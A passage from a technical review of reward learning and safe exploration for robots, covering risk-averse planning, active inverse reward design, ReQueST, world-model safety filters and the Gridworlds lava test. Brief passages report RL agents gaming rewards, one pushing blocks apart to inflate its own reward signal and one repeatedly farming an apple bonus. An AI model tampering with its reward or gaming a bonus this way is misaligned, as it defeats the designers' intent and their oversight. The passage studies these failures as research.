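Pessimism can also build up along a route. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) places an agent above a lava pit and makes it uncertain about where each move will land, rather than about the reward. Leaving the grid on the right earns 3 points, quitting on the left costs 2 and falling into the lava costs 15. An agent that judges its whole future from the start by the worst 18% of outcomes heads for the right exit from every cell. If the agent instead applies the same pessimism again at each step, to values that are already pessimistic, it quits at the start. Three such assessments in a row can base its decision on outcomes with a combined probability of 0.18³, or about 0.6%.

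Some over-caution is avoidable without taking more risk. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) also studies risky movement under a known reward, and shows that several policies can tie for the best CVaR. It then chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. The same idea works for uncertain terrain. Suppose that instead of lava, the short path crosses a cell worth −4, 0 or +4. The path's worst case is −8, the same as the detour's, but its average is −4. A worst-case planner has no reason to prefer either path, so it can break the tie by average and take the short one.

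### Choosing between candidate rewards

A cautious robot avoids unfamiliar ground, so it never learns what that ground is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the posterior well. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). The program offers the designer a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one that produces the best behaviour on the training map. The program then updates its posterior with the IRD model before choosing the next set.

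They explain the advantage with a program that buys flights. Alice wants a cheap flight, but she would pay 5 dollars more to avoid a stop and 3 dollars more to avoid flying overnight. For the flights on offer, a reward function that penalises only price and stops makes the program choose the 7-dollar nonstop flight she wants. She doesn't notice that she left out overnight flights, and the next time the program buys one. IRD treats her function as evidence only about which flight was best, so her view of overnight flights remains unknown. The active method therefore offers her two functions that both ignore stops. One would make the program buy a 6-dollar overnight flight, and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice of the more expensive one is evidence that she dislikes flying overnight.

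Comparisons between poor options can give information that the choice of the best option doesn't. Suppose the designer is perfectly reliable and there are five candidate reward functions. Asking for the best one has five possible answers. Asking about enough pairs can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings is the designer's.

The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain,

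gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average runs over the posterior. The subtraction removes uncertainty that comes only from the designer's unreliability. Suppose the designer sees the two-path map, β is 1, and the program asks her to choose between a function that takes the short path and one that takes the long path. The entropy of her answer is about 0.92 bits, of which 0.05 is noise, so the question yields about 0.87 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely lava weights. On a map without lava, a question of this kind would yield nothing about lava.

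Mindermann and colleagues designed two kinds of query. A discrete query is a short list of complete reward functions. A feature query lets the designer adjust one to three weights while the program fixes the rest at informative values. Inference takes less computation than in the original IRD because the normalising constant covers only the reward functions in the query.

Their navigation test, Chilly World, is a ten-by-ten grid with random walls and 20 objects. The robot should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones, and it is given its distance to each object. The program asked a simulated designer 20 questions about one training map, and the designer answered from the true reward, with some noise. The program selected from a million candidate reward functions. It then used the posterior mean to plan on 100 test maps, which had the same objects in other places, and recorded regret.

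In a smaller trial with 10,000 candidates, short lists chosen at random led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five questions. Longer lists did better on the first question, but short ones overtook them once the program had roughly found the best behaviour and had to learn about the alternatives. Choosing questions for their information gain worked better than choosing them at random. Growing a list one function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists.

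Another trial used a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. The program could recover it from questions about simple weighted sums, as long as its candidate rewards included the interactions. When the program wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident but its regret stayed high. A cautious planner would not have detected this error, because samples from the program's posterior would have agreed with one another.

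Chilly World has no unfamiliar objects at test time. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training map, such as the lava in Lavaland. They propose designing new environments to address this, and leave studies with real designers to future work.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication of how people handle such choices. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions in a test task called Hungry-Thirsty. In one condition they saw only the functions. In the other they also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well each function's ranking of behaviours matched that of the person whose wishes it should capture. With the score, they picked functions that led to good policies 41% more often. Practitioners evidently make mistakes when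 they judge a reward function by its formula. Active IRD may avoid some of these mistakes by letting the designer look at the resulting paths, but the simulated answers don't test that.

### New features, batch by batch

A program can query the designer about lava only after lava appears on a map that the designer judges. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore continues the queries after deployment. The robot stores the maps it encounters until it has a batch. The program then queries the designer about all of them, and the updated posterior becomes the starting point for the next batch. A cautious planner controls the robot in the meantime.

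The maps are grids of twelve cells by twelve with walls, a starting cell and one or more goals. Every other cell has a list of feature values. Liampas used a fixed set of test maps and four measures:

- Test regret is the true reward of the optimal planner minus that of a planner that uses the posterior mean.
- Risk-averse regret is the same difference for a cautious planner.
- Test variance is the variance of the mean planner's total reward across weights sampled from the posterior.
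- Risk-averse variance is the same quantity for the cautious planner.

The two variances measure the program's uncertainty about the value of its own paths. None of the quantities above is a hazard rate, and a path with low variance can still be bad if the posterior is wrong.

When all features were present from the start, asking about several maps sped up learning considerably. On a single map, the earlier method came close to the optimum after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method identified it in all three configurations.

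| Batches | Maps per batch | Questions per batch | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Each answer leads to one Bayesian update, which Liampas calls an inference. In the last row, a single question to the designer on ten maps was enough.

For the test with new features, Liampas used six batches of five maps, with two questions per batch. Some features had a value of zero on every map until the batch that introduced them. The program reached optimal performance after about 40 inferences. While its uncertainty was still high, the cautious planner's variance was almost half that of the mean planner.

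Each batch has ten inferences, two on each of five maps. This result calls for caution because the 40th inference comes at the end of the fourth batch, before the last two batches introduce their features. One possible explanation is that the program selects from a fixed set of complete reward functions. If that set is a finite sample, as it was for Mindermann and colleagues, the weights of familiar features may be enough to identify one function, which also contains weights for features that have not yet appeared. These weights are correct in the simulation because the true reward belongs to the set. If a real designer's wishes matched no function in the set, the program would assign the wrong weights to the new terrain with high confidence.

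Liampas compared four cautious planners. Two took each cell's average reward and subtracted its variance multiplied by a coefficient of 1 or 100. The other two used each cell's worst reward over 10 or 100 samples. The planner with a coefficient of 1 did best on both regret and variance. The coefficient has no natural value, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the averages by ten and the variances by a hundred. On the two-path map, where the lava weight has a variance of about 67, a planner with a coefficient of 1 would accept a detour of up to 70 steps to avoid one lava cell, and one with a coefficient of 100 would accept a detour of more than 6,600.

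The stronger forms of caution made the robot stay close to its starting cell. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", because the planner gives certainty so much weight that it ignores the goal. An extreme version could even choose a harmful action over a useful one because there was little uncertainty about how bad the harmful action was. Even the best cautious planner lost a lot of reward while the posterior was uncertain, which was when the robot needed caution. Its regret dropped abruptly at about the time the mean planner also became optimal.

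The answers again came from a program that knew the true reward, which answered each question separately for every map. A person would have to make forty judgements for forty inferences. Liampas also tried asking for a single answer per batch, but the posterior then did not converge on one reward function. A function that works best on one map can be the worst on another, so a single answer gives little information about any of them.

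### Separate rewards for separate maps

The study in which thirty people moved sliders to reproduce a path comes from Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They let the designer write a different reward for each map and treat every one as evidence about the same true reward:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N).

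The formula assumes that, given the true reward, what she writes for one map does not depend on what she wrote for the others.

Suppose only one of five maps has water. The designer sets the water slider to −10 there and leaves it at zero on the other four. Averaging her five reward functions would give water a weight of −2. The four zeros don't change the IRD model's estimate, because the water weight had no effect on those maps. The combined posterior therefore includes information about every terrain that appears on at least one map, even if no map has them all. Terrain that appears on no map keeps its prior.

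Ratner and colleagues repeated the comparison with 60 people and a simulated robot arm. Participants set weights on the arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the grid and arm experiments, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than finding one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of this improvement might have come from the inference, so they also applied the IRD model to the single reward. That lowered its regret, but separate rewards still did better.

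In further experiments on grids, each with 80 people, the method's advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, both tasks were easy, and with all five, the designer had to consider every terrain at once with either method. Separate rewards led to lower regret whether there were three, five, seven or nine maps, but they saved significant time only with five. Maps on which few reward functions produced the right path took people longer but led to lower regret later, because a correct answer on such a map rules out more candidates.

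In the arm study too, participants copied a path that the experimenters chose. Ratner and colleagues planned using the posterior mean, so a robot using their method on new terrain would have the same problem as the averaging robot on the two-path map.

### Searching for a scene that exposes a bad reward

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program choose the maps. It computes a posterior from the reward functions written so far and looks for an environment in which another answer would be most informative. The designer watches the behavior her current reward produces there and revises the reward.

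They tested this on a simulated three-lane road, where a car has to merge into the left lane among two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, including speed, distance to other cars and control effort. They varied the positions of the vehicles and cones to create 274,000 development scenes and 91,000 deployment scenes, and placed the other cars closer to the robot's car in the deployment scenes. In each round, the program compared 64 random development scenes using 500 posterior samples, which took about four minutes.

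With simulated designers, the chosen scenes led to lower regret than random scenes or scenes ranked as difficult because cars and cones were close by. Closeness was a poor predictor of where a reward fails. In one of the most revealing scenes, the robot's car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 reward designs over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward this time, so the experimenters counted violations of seven rules against driving too fast, driving too slowly, harsh control, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The rewards designed with the program's scenes caused the fewest violations on the deployment scenes. In some of the scenes that experts rated worst, the car broke no rules but only narrowly avoided a collision, so a search for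 rule violations alone would have missed these scenes.

The sample of experts is small, and the evidence concerns new arrangements of familiar things. He and Dragan state that the method works best when the development scenes include every situation the robot will meet in deployment, but a generator that places only cars and cones can't produce an icy road.

Another way to use such failures is to keep the written reward and learn only its errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025) adds a correction to the proxy reward for particular movements, learned from people's preferences between paths. If the proxy omits lava, a penalty on movements into lava would be enough. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. But to learn the lava penalty,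 it would need a comparison that includes a path through lava.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates both the environment and the paths to compare. An inner loop samples reward weights from the posterior, keeps a varied selection, and computes the best path for each. It then finds the pair of paths whose comparison would be most informative. An outer loop changes the environment and reruns the inner loop, searching for the environment that gives the most informative comparison. In the navigation task, the program can change the roads' terrain, for example from grass to gravel, before asking a person which of two delivery routes they prefer.

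This is close to the remedy that Mindermann and colleagues proposed for absent features. Tung and colleagues report that their method learns more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants in their user study reported a lower mental workload. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), found that the learned rewards also carried over better to new environments in tests on a gridworld and street maps. It notes that training a policy for every sampled reward can take a long time. The navigation task in the 2026 version has four surfaces (paved ground, grass, asphalt and concrete), so the program could not ask about lava unless someone added it to the list.

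## ReQueST: learning about a trap without entering it

Reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST), a method by Reddy and colleagues, builds a simulator from recordings of the robot, searches it for informative situations, and asks a person to label them. A robot can therefore learn that a place is dangerous without going there. ReQueST predates the program of Tung and colleagues and, unlike that program, needs no list of terrains. It asks about single movements, whereas Mindermann and colleagues asked the designer to choose between complete reward functions.

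### From recordings to a route

The method has five steps.

1. The robot moves around the training environment, and a program learns a world model from the recordings. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Reddy and colleagues recorded random movement, but suggest that safe demonstrations or records of past accidents would also work.
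2. The program composes an imagined path, adjusting its states and actions until the path scores well on a chosen objective.
3. The user labels each movement on the path as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The program retrains an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task, on every label collected so far. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
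5. The robot plans inside the world model with the learned reward. It looks many steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again, a technique called model predictive control.

When the states are camera images, a neural network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, the latent state. Another network turns the list back into a picture for the user to view. The user also labels a few imperfect demonstrations to give the reward model some initial training data.

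Each network in the ensemble gives a probability to each of the three labels. The program averages these probabilities and computes

R̂ = p(good)·R_good + p(unsafe)·R_unsafe + p(neutral)·R_neutral.

In the navigation test, the three constants were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A place with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, slightly less than neutral ground. The planner uses only the networks' average, so disagreement among them does not affect the route it chooses, and any caution comes from the −10 for unsafe places.

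The constants can also encourage risk. In a second test, a simulated car earned 10 for reaching new road and lost 1 for leaving the road. If a movement must end on either new road or grass, these values make it better than staying on old road unless the chance of ending on grass is more than 91%. Reddy and colleagues chose the values to keep the car from being too cautious.

### Four objectives and a weight on realism

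The ideal query is the one whose answer would most improve the robot's later performance. Computing that improvement is intractable, and the program doesn't know the test environment. ReQueST instead uses four substitute measures and composes a separate path for each.

The first objective looks for disagreement within the ensemble:

J_u(τ) = average over the steps of path τ of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

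Here m is the number of networks, pᵢ is the list of label probabilities from network i, and p̄ is the average of these lists. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q) over the labels, which is zero when the lists p and q are the same.

Suppose that for one movement, two of four networks assign a probability of 0.9 to "unsafe" and 0.1 to "neutral", and the other two do the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each label, and the disagreement is about 0.37. If all four networks assign 0.5 to each label for a second movement, the average and the predicted reward of −5 are the same, but the disagreement is zero. Under this measure, only the first movement is worth asking about, because all four networks give the second the same borderline prediction.

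The disagreement measure is also zero if all four networks confidently classify a patch of lava as good. Reddy and colleagues train every network on all the labels and vary only the random seed, so disagreement about unfamiliar ground depends on how differently the networks extrapolate from the same labels.

The second objective maximizes predicted reward. If the model wrongly rates some behaviour as excellent, this search is likely to find it, and the user can correct the model before any robot acts on the error. The third minimizes predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states to the training data. The fourth maximizes novelty. It compares each state on the new path with every state already labelled, scores each pair as −exp(−distance), and takes the average. Two identical states score −1 and two states a distance of 1 apart score about −0.37, so the search moves away from states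 the user has already seen.

An unrestricted search can produce nonsense, such as a picture that no camera would take. The program therefore maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability of the path under the world model and λ is the weight on realism. If λ is 0.1, making a path ten times less probable costs 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. That price would be worth paying to raise the disagreement from zero to 0.37. At λ = 0, realism costs nothing. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for a version in which every next state has to be the one that the world model predicts.

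### A trap near the opposite corner

The navigation test takes place in a square with sides of length 1, with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. In training, the robot starts at (0, 0), the lower left corner. In the test, it starts at (1, 1), close to the trap, and has to go around it to reach the goal. The terrain and the rules of movement stay the same.

The labels came from a program that checked whether each position lay in the goal, in the trap or in neither. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that could get labels only for positions the robot had visited in training. One baseline drove the robot towards whatever the current reward model rated highly, and the other moved it at random. They ran each method with three random seeds.

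ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state in an evaluation set, and its robot never entered the trap. The baselines recognised none of the unsafe states, and their robots crashed in 75% of test runs. In the remaining quarter or so, the baseline robots stayed out of the trap but still didn't reach the goal, so a hazard rate would count those runs as safe even though the robots never completed the task.

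The positions of the queries show how the reward model improved. The demonstrations ran up and to the right, through neutral ground and into the goal. At first the model extrapolated that going further in that direction was better, so the first searches for high reward produced queries in the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled those positions neutral. Later searches for high reward produced queries inside the goal, and searches for low reward produced queries inside the trap. Disagreement was highest around the edges of both regions, and queries there refined the model's estimate of their shapes. The search for novelty produced queries in the corners of the square, which established that neither region extended that far.

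When Reddy and colleagues removed the objectives one at a time, performance in this test fell only when they removed the disagreement queries. In the car test, the low-reward queries mattered most because unsafe states were rare in ordinary driving.

### Why only one method could learn about the trap

Unlike the lava in Lavaland, the trap was present in training. The far corner was 1.41 away and the robot could move up to 0.01 per step for 1,000 steps, so it could have driven straight there in about 142 steps. Random movement rarely gets that far, because 1,000 steps of the maximum length in independent directions typically leave a robot about 0.3 from where it began. The reward-seeking baseline was also unlikely to go there, since it already had a goal nearby.

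In this test, ReQueST could query any position on the map without travelling there. Each query was a single jump from the starting corner, with λ set to zero, and the simulated user in effect reported what was at the new position. The baselines lacked this ability, and the comparison mostly measures its value.

Another comparison in the same paper shows more clearly what the four objectives add, because the baseline could also ask about any position but chose positions uniformly at random. ReQueST needed fewer labels than this baseline to reach an accurate reward model. Random choice works reasonably well on a small flat map. If the trap were a circle with a radius of 0.1, it would cover about 3% of the square, and 100 random positions would include at least one inside it about 96% of the time. In ten dimensions, a ball of that radius fills less than a billionth of the unit cube, so random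 queries would almost never land in it. This may explain why the objectives made a larger difference in the car test, where the states were images.

Reddy and colleagues compared only two realism weights in the navigation test, λ = 0 and λ = ∞. They call this a "sanity check" in which λ = 0 should do best and λ = ∞ should fail. If the speed limit and the one-step length also applied to the λ = ∞ queries, none of them could have gone more than 0.01 from the starting corner. The result confirms that the program worked as intended, but it gives no independent evidence about how realistic a query should be.

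When the robot started from (0, 0) again after training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. Labels from real paths are at least as useful as ReQueST's when the robot will keep using those paths.

The world model is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to unfamiliar terrain, because no experiment in the paper required a learned world model to generate something missing from its training data. In the navigation test, Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement by hand instead of learning them. In a test with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but they trained the image generator on all ten digits, so it could already produce the ones that were supposed to be new. In the car test, the program did learn its world model from recordings, but the starting conditions were the same in training and testing.

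### Apples, cliffs and dangerous blocks

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated user with paid contractors and the flat square with a three-dimensional arena. The agent sees the arena in small first-person colour images and collects apples by moving close to them. Two apples are in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button.

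One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the hazard was a pair of red blocks, and the distance between them determined the reward that an ordinary learning agent received. Touching the blocks counted as unsafe because an agent that pushed them apart would change its own reward signal. Rahtz and colleagues built each version in three sizes, and the larger arenas were easier because the hazards were further from the apples.

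Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena, with instructions to cover as much of it as possible while avoiding the hazard. A world model was then trained on about 15,000 of their recordings. One contractor spent another 10 hours on reward sketches. For each short video generated by the world model, the contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped straight to −1 near an edge or a block.

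The first 500 sketches covered imagined videos of random movement, and the other 200 covered videos that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues did not use the disagreement or novelty objectives, so their results do not show how ensemble disagreement works with human labels.

In the cliff-edge arenas, ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. All of ReQueST's training falls came from mistakes contractors made while recording. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learned from the true reward, collected all three apples, but only after more than 900 falls even in the best case. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell in about half of its runs.

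In the arenas with blocks, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly failed. The agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high value and hid any reward it got from apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although it touched the blocks more often in the small arenas.

In a control experiment, Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model and collected new sketches. The agent was about as safe as before. This is the best evidence in either paper that the method lets a robot learn about a hazard without anyone entering it, because neither the world model nor the reward model was trained on any example of the agent falling. The training data did include many close views of the edge, which the contractor had marked as bad.

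The edge remained familiar even with the falls removed. In both training and testing, the starting position, the locations of the two open apples and the colours of the walls and floor varied from run to run. Each open apple appeared in one of eight possible locations. Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate world model for each of the six combinations of hazard and arena size, so no model trained in a small arena was used in a large one. Their "3 to 20 times" figure compares the harm done during learning, not how well the agent copes with new terrain.

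In the version of the arena with blocks, they also always started the agent where its first image was likely to show the blocks, because the world model tended to generate blocks in arbitrary places from other starting points.

Rahtz and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method:

- People can supply enough safe exploration. Twenty contractors could share the work in a simple arena, but few people can fly a helicopter safely.
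- States close to danger exist and look different from safe ones. A robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor gives no such warning before it lets go. Training with plastic cups might help if the world model generalises to porcelain.
- A person can recognise an unsafe state, or at least some wider set of states that surrounds it.

The learned simulator was also slow and imperfect. To plan, the program simulated 128 action sequences of 100 steps each, chose the best and carried out its first 50 steps. Even with 50 machines, an episode of about 15 seconds took about 15 minutes to run. Apples sometimes faded in and out of the simulated images, and long sequences could become a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to check the agent inside the world model before deployment, but the model was not good enough. They chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the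 "real" arena, and acknowledge that nobody could do this with a real robot.

Rahtz and colleagues also had to add a reward by hand. The sketches depended on the distance to the nearest apple, so a perfect agent would have walked up to an apple and stopped. They gave the agent a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, and it could repeat this with the same apple.

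### Human labels and simulated labels

A simulated user in the square world reads the robot's exact position, always answers and never makes a mistake, whereas people have to judge a blurry video. The contractor's instructions were to draw zero if a clip was too distorted to follow and to ignore any half-visible apple. Distances were hard to judge consistently, which mattered because the apple bonus depended on exact reward values.

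The type of label also made a large difference. When Rahtz and colleagues used the original method's good, unsafe and neutral labels instead of sketches, the agent could barely collect one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined videos showed the agent collecting an apple, which left few examples of "good". A sketch gives information about nearly every frame, including those where an apple is still far away.

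Reddy and colleagues simulated the user when they tested ReQueST on the car task. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* describes a rerun with a real person. The paper rules out simulated labels for this purpose because the hand-written reward applies to the real game and doesn't correspond to the states that a world model generates.

Computing one imagined path of 50 steps took 3 minutes and 14 seconds. The model with the highest score and the least driving on grass needed 75 such paths, so the person waited about four hours for questions and spent about another 100 minutes answering them. Alternatively, someone drove the car inside the learned simulator for a total of 5 minutes, visiting unsafe places on purpose, and the program took its questions from those drives. The resulting clips were more varied, with a diversity score of 25.6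 against 14.4. With the same kind of labels, the car also scored higher, though the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.06), and there was no difference in how often it drove on grass.

This is a serious challenge to the search central to ReQueST, at least for tasks that people understand. A driver knows to try the grass without help from an optimiser. The search may still help where people all overlook the same situations. The two sets of clips overlapped only partly, and a few regions appeared only in the program's queries. The paper suggests that these were probably rare, low-priority situations. That is a reasonable view for a racing game, but less so when a rare situation could be dangerous, such as driving near a cliff.

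Two people also answered the same 600 questions, each comparing two imagined clips. They said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which they preferred.

| Questions | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both people skipped | 172 | Clip distorted or ambiguous |
| At least one clip unsafe | 325 | 6 disagreements among the 293 that both answered (2%) |
| Both clips safe | 103 | 22 disagreements among the 97 that both answered (23%) |

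The two people largely agreed about danger when they could tell what they were looking at, but both gave up on more than a quarter of the questions, whereas a simulated user would have answered them all. In a separate test with deliberately altered answers, the reward model performed only slightly worse when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but it failed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

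The second person marked most borderline positions at the edge of the road as safe, while the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second person's answers came slightly closer to the grass but still stayed off it. A simulated user has one exact boundary, so a test with simulated labels cannot reveal this kind of variation between people.

### When the world model has never seen the hazard

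Robotics researchers plan with learned world models and now also use them to check an action before a robot carries it out. Such a check, called a latent safety filter, works on the world model's compressed states and replaces an action that could lead to failure with a safer one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 remove a hazard from the recordings or change the movement after training, and the ReQueST experiments did neither.

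Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model of a small simulated car without any recordings of it entering a forbidden rectangle. When they then used the model to predict the car driving in, the predicted video showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere on the map. This is a problem for any method that asks people to label paths generated by a model, because a person watching that video would see a car on safe ground and could reasonably label it neutral.

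Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat uncertain predictions as failures in their own right. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and the filter avoids movements for which the predictions differ by more than a threshold. They set the threshold from held-out recordings so that normal movement rarely exceeds it. The filter uses disagreement about the next state to avoid movements, whereas ReQueST uses disagreement about reward to choose questions.

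In one test, the car stayed out of two failure strips at the edges of the map in all 1,000 safe recordings. The filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, but raising its threshold by 0.3 reduced its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%. The recordings covered most of the safe ground and none of the unsafe ground, so the unfamiliar ground was nearly the same as the unsafe ground. On a map with unfamiliar but harmless ground, the filter would keep the car away from that ground too.

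Disagreement can also stay low when the predictions are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved one and a half times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. All the networks had learned the normal speed from the same recordings, so they all kept predicting that speed inside the zone.

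Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes next. The error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone. Their filter then used a wider range of possible states, chose its action for the worst case among them, and steered the car away in time. As they acknowledge, the method is reactive, because the error appears only once the robot is on the changed ground. That is early enough on a slippery approach to an obstacle, but with lava or a cliff edge the first surprising observation may come too late.

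The same study shows that disagreement can also be too high. In a simulated task with a robot arm, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures after the experimenters changed the timing of predictions and observations. It did this by intervening so often that the arm frequently stalled and left the task unfinished.

A world model's latent state can omit even a hazard that is clearly visible in the camera images. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used a planner to steer a ball through a small maze containing a randomly placed block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter based on the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The latent state had dropped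 the block, although the images showed it. A separate network, trained only on labels of safe and unsafe actions, led to the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter, after setting all the filters to miss about 2% of hazards in recorded data.

| Filter reads | Reached goal | Stopped without contact | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
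|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach the goal, and the last two cover all 150 runs. The filters that could not reliably locate the block rejected many safe actions to compensate, so they look better than the separate network when judged only by collisions.

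This matters for ReQueST because its reward model in the car test also takes latent states as input. If the compression drops a hazard, two scenes that need different labels become the same input, and more labels cannot separate them. The user may not notice the missing hazard either, since the pictures they label come from the same latent states. The risk depends on how the encoder is trained. The encoder that Mootz and colleagues tested learned mainly to predict its own next latent state. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the picture, so it should be more likely to keep a visible object. Rahtz and colleagues' reward model used the predicted images directly.

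A world model can also predict rewards and costs. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the program learns the reward and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour along with the rules of movement. It estimates the uncertainty of each, and the planner uses a reward and cost adjusted for that uncertainty. *AnySafe* (2025) changes the safety filter but not the world model, so that a user can specify a new hazard while the robot is running by supplying a picture of it. The researchers train the filter inside an already trained world model, using many different pictures as the hazard. They take those pictures from the world model's training data, so the filter gets no practice with terrain missing from that data.

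## Moved lava with a known reward: AI Safety Gridworlds

When a robot with a learned reward enters a hazard, the fault may lie in the reward, in the learned behaviour or in how the robot reads the map. As a control, an experimenter can rule out the reward by training an agent on one that already penalises lava and then moving the lava. If the agent still walks into it, a missing reward term cannot be the reason.

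Leike and colleagues provided such a test in 2017. Their suite involves no reward learning, so the agents receive rewards directly from the environment.

### The lava map

Leike and colleagues published code with one training map and two test maps. Each map has five rows and seven columns inside its walls. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right. In rows with lava, the lava fills the third, fourth and fifth cells.

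| Row | Training map | Test map 1 | Test map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start and goal) | Lava | Lava | Clear |
| 2 | Clear | Lava | Clear |
| 3 | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 4 | Clear | Clear | Lava |
| 5 | Lava | Clear | Lava |

The agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 50 for reaching the goal and loses 50 for entering lava. Reaching either one ends the run, which otherwise stops after 100 moves. On the lava map, the hidden performance function is the same as this visible reward. Leike and colleagues call this a robustness problem, and use "specification problem" for maps where the visible reward leaves something out.

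On the training map, the best route goes down one row, across directly beneath the lava and back up. It takes 8 moves and scores 42. The program picks one of two test maps at random. On test map 1, the row beneath the lava is lava too, and the best route takes 10 moves and scores 40. On test map 2, the agent can walk straight along the top and score 44.

Row 3 is clear on all three maps, and a route along it always takes 10 moves and scores 40. A comment in the code describes this as the intended solution, a cautious path that works wherever the lava goes. But maximising the training reward favours the route beside the lava, which scores 2 points more. The other solution is for the agent to look at each new map and steer around the lava.

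### What A2C and Rainbow did

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C, which adjusts a policy directly, and Rainbow, which estimates the value of each move. They trained each for a million steps from 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the test maps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5.

These scores are lower than an agent would get by quickly falling into the lava. An agent that repeated the best training route exactly would enter the lava on its third move on test map 1, scoring −53, and reach the goal on test map 2, scoring 42, for an average of −5.5. The trained agents did far worse because the changed picture disrupted their behaviour even where the old route was still safe. Leike and colleagues saw some agents head straight for the lava and others bump into the same wall for the whole run.

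Bumping into a wall for 100 moves scores −100, about twice the loss from an early fall into lava. If no run reached the goal and every fall scored about −55, then about 40% of Rainbow's runs and half of A2C's lasted the full 100 moves and would count as safe in a hazard rate.

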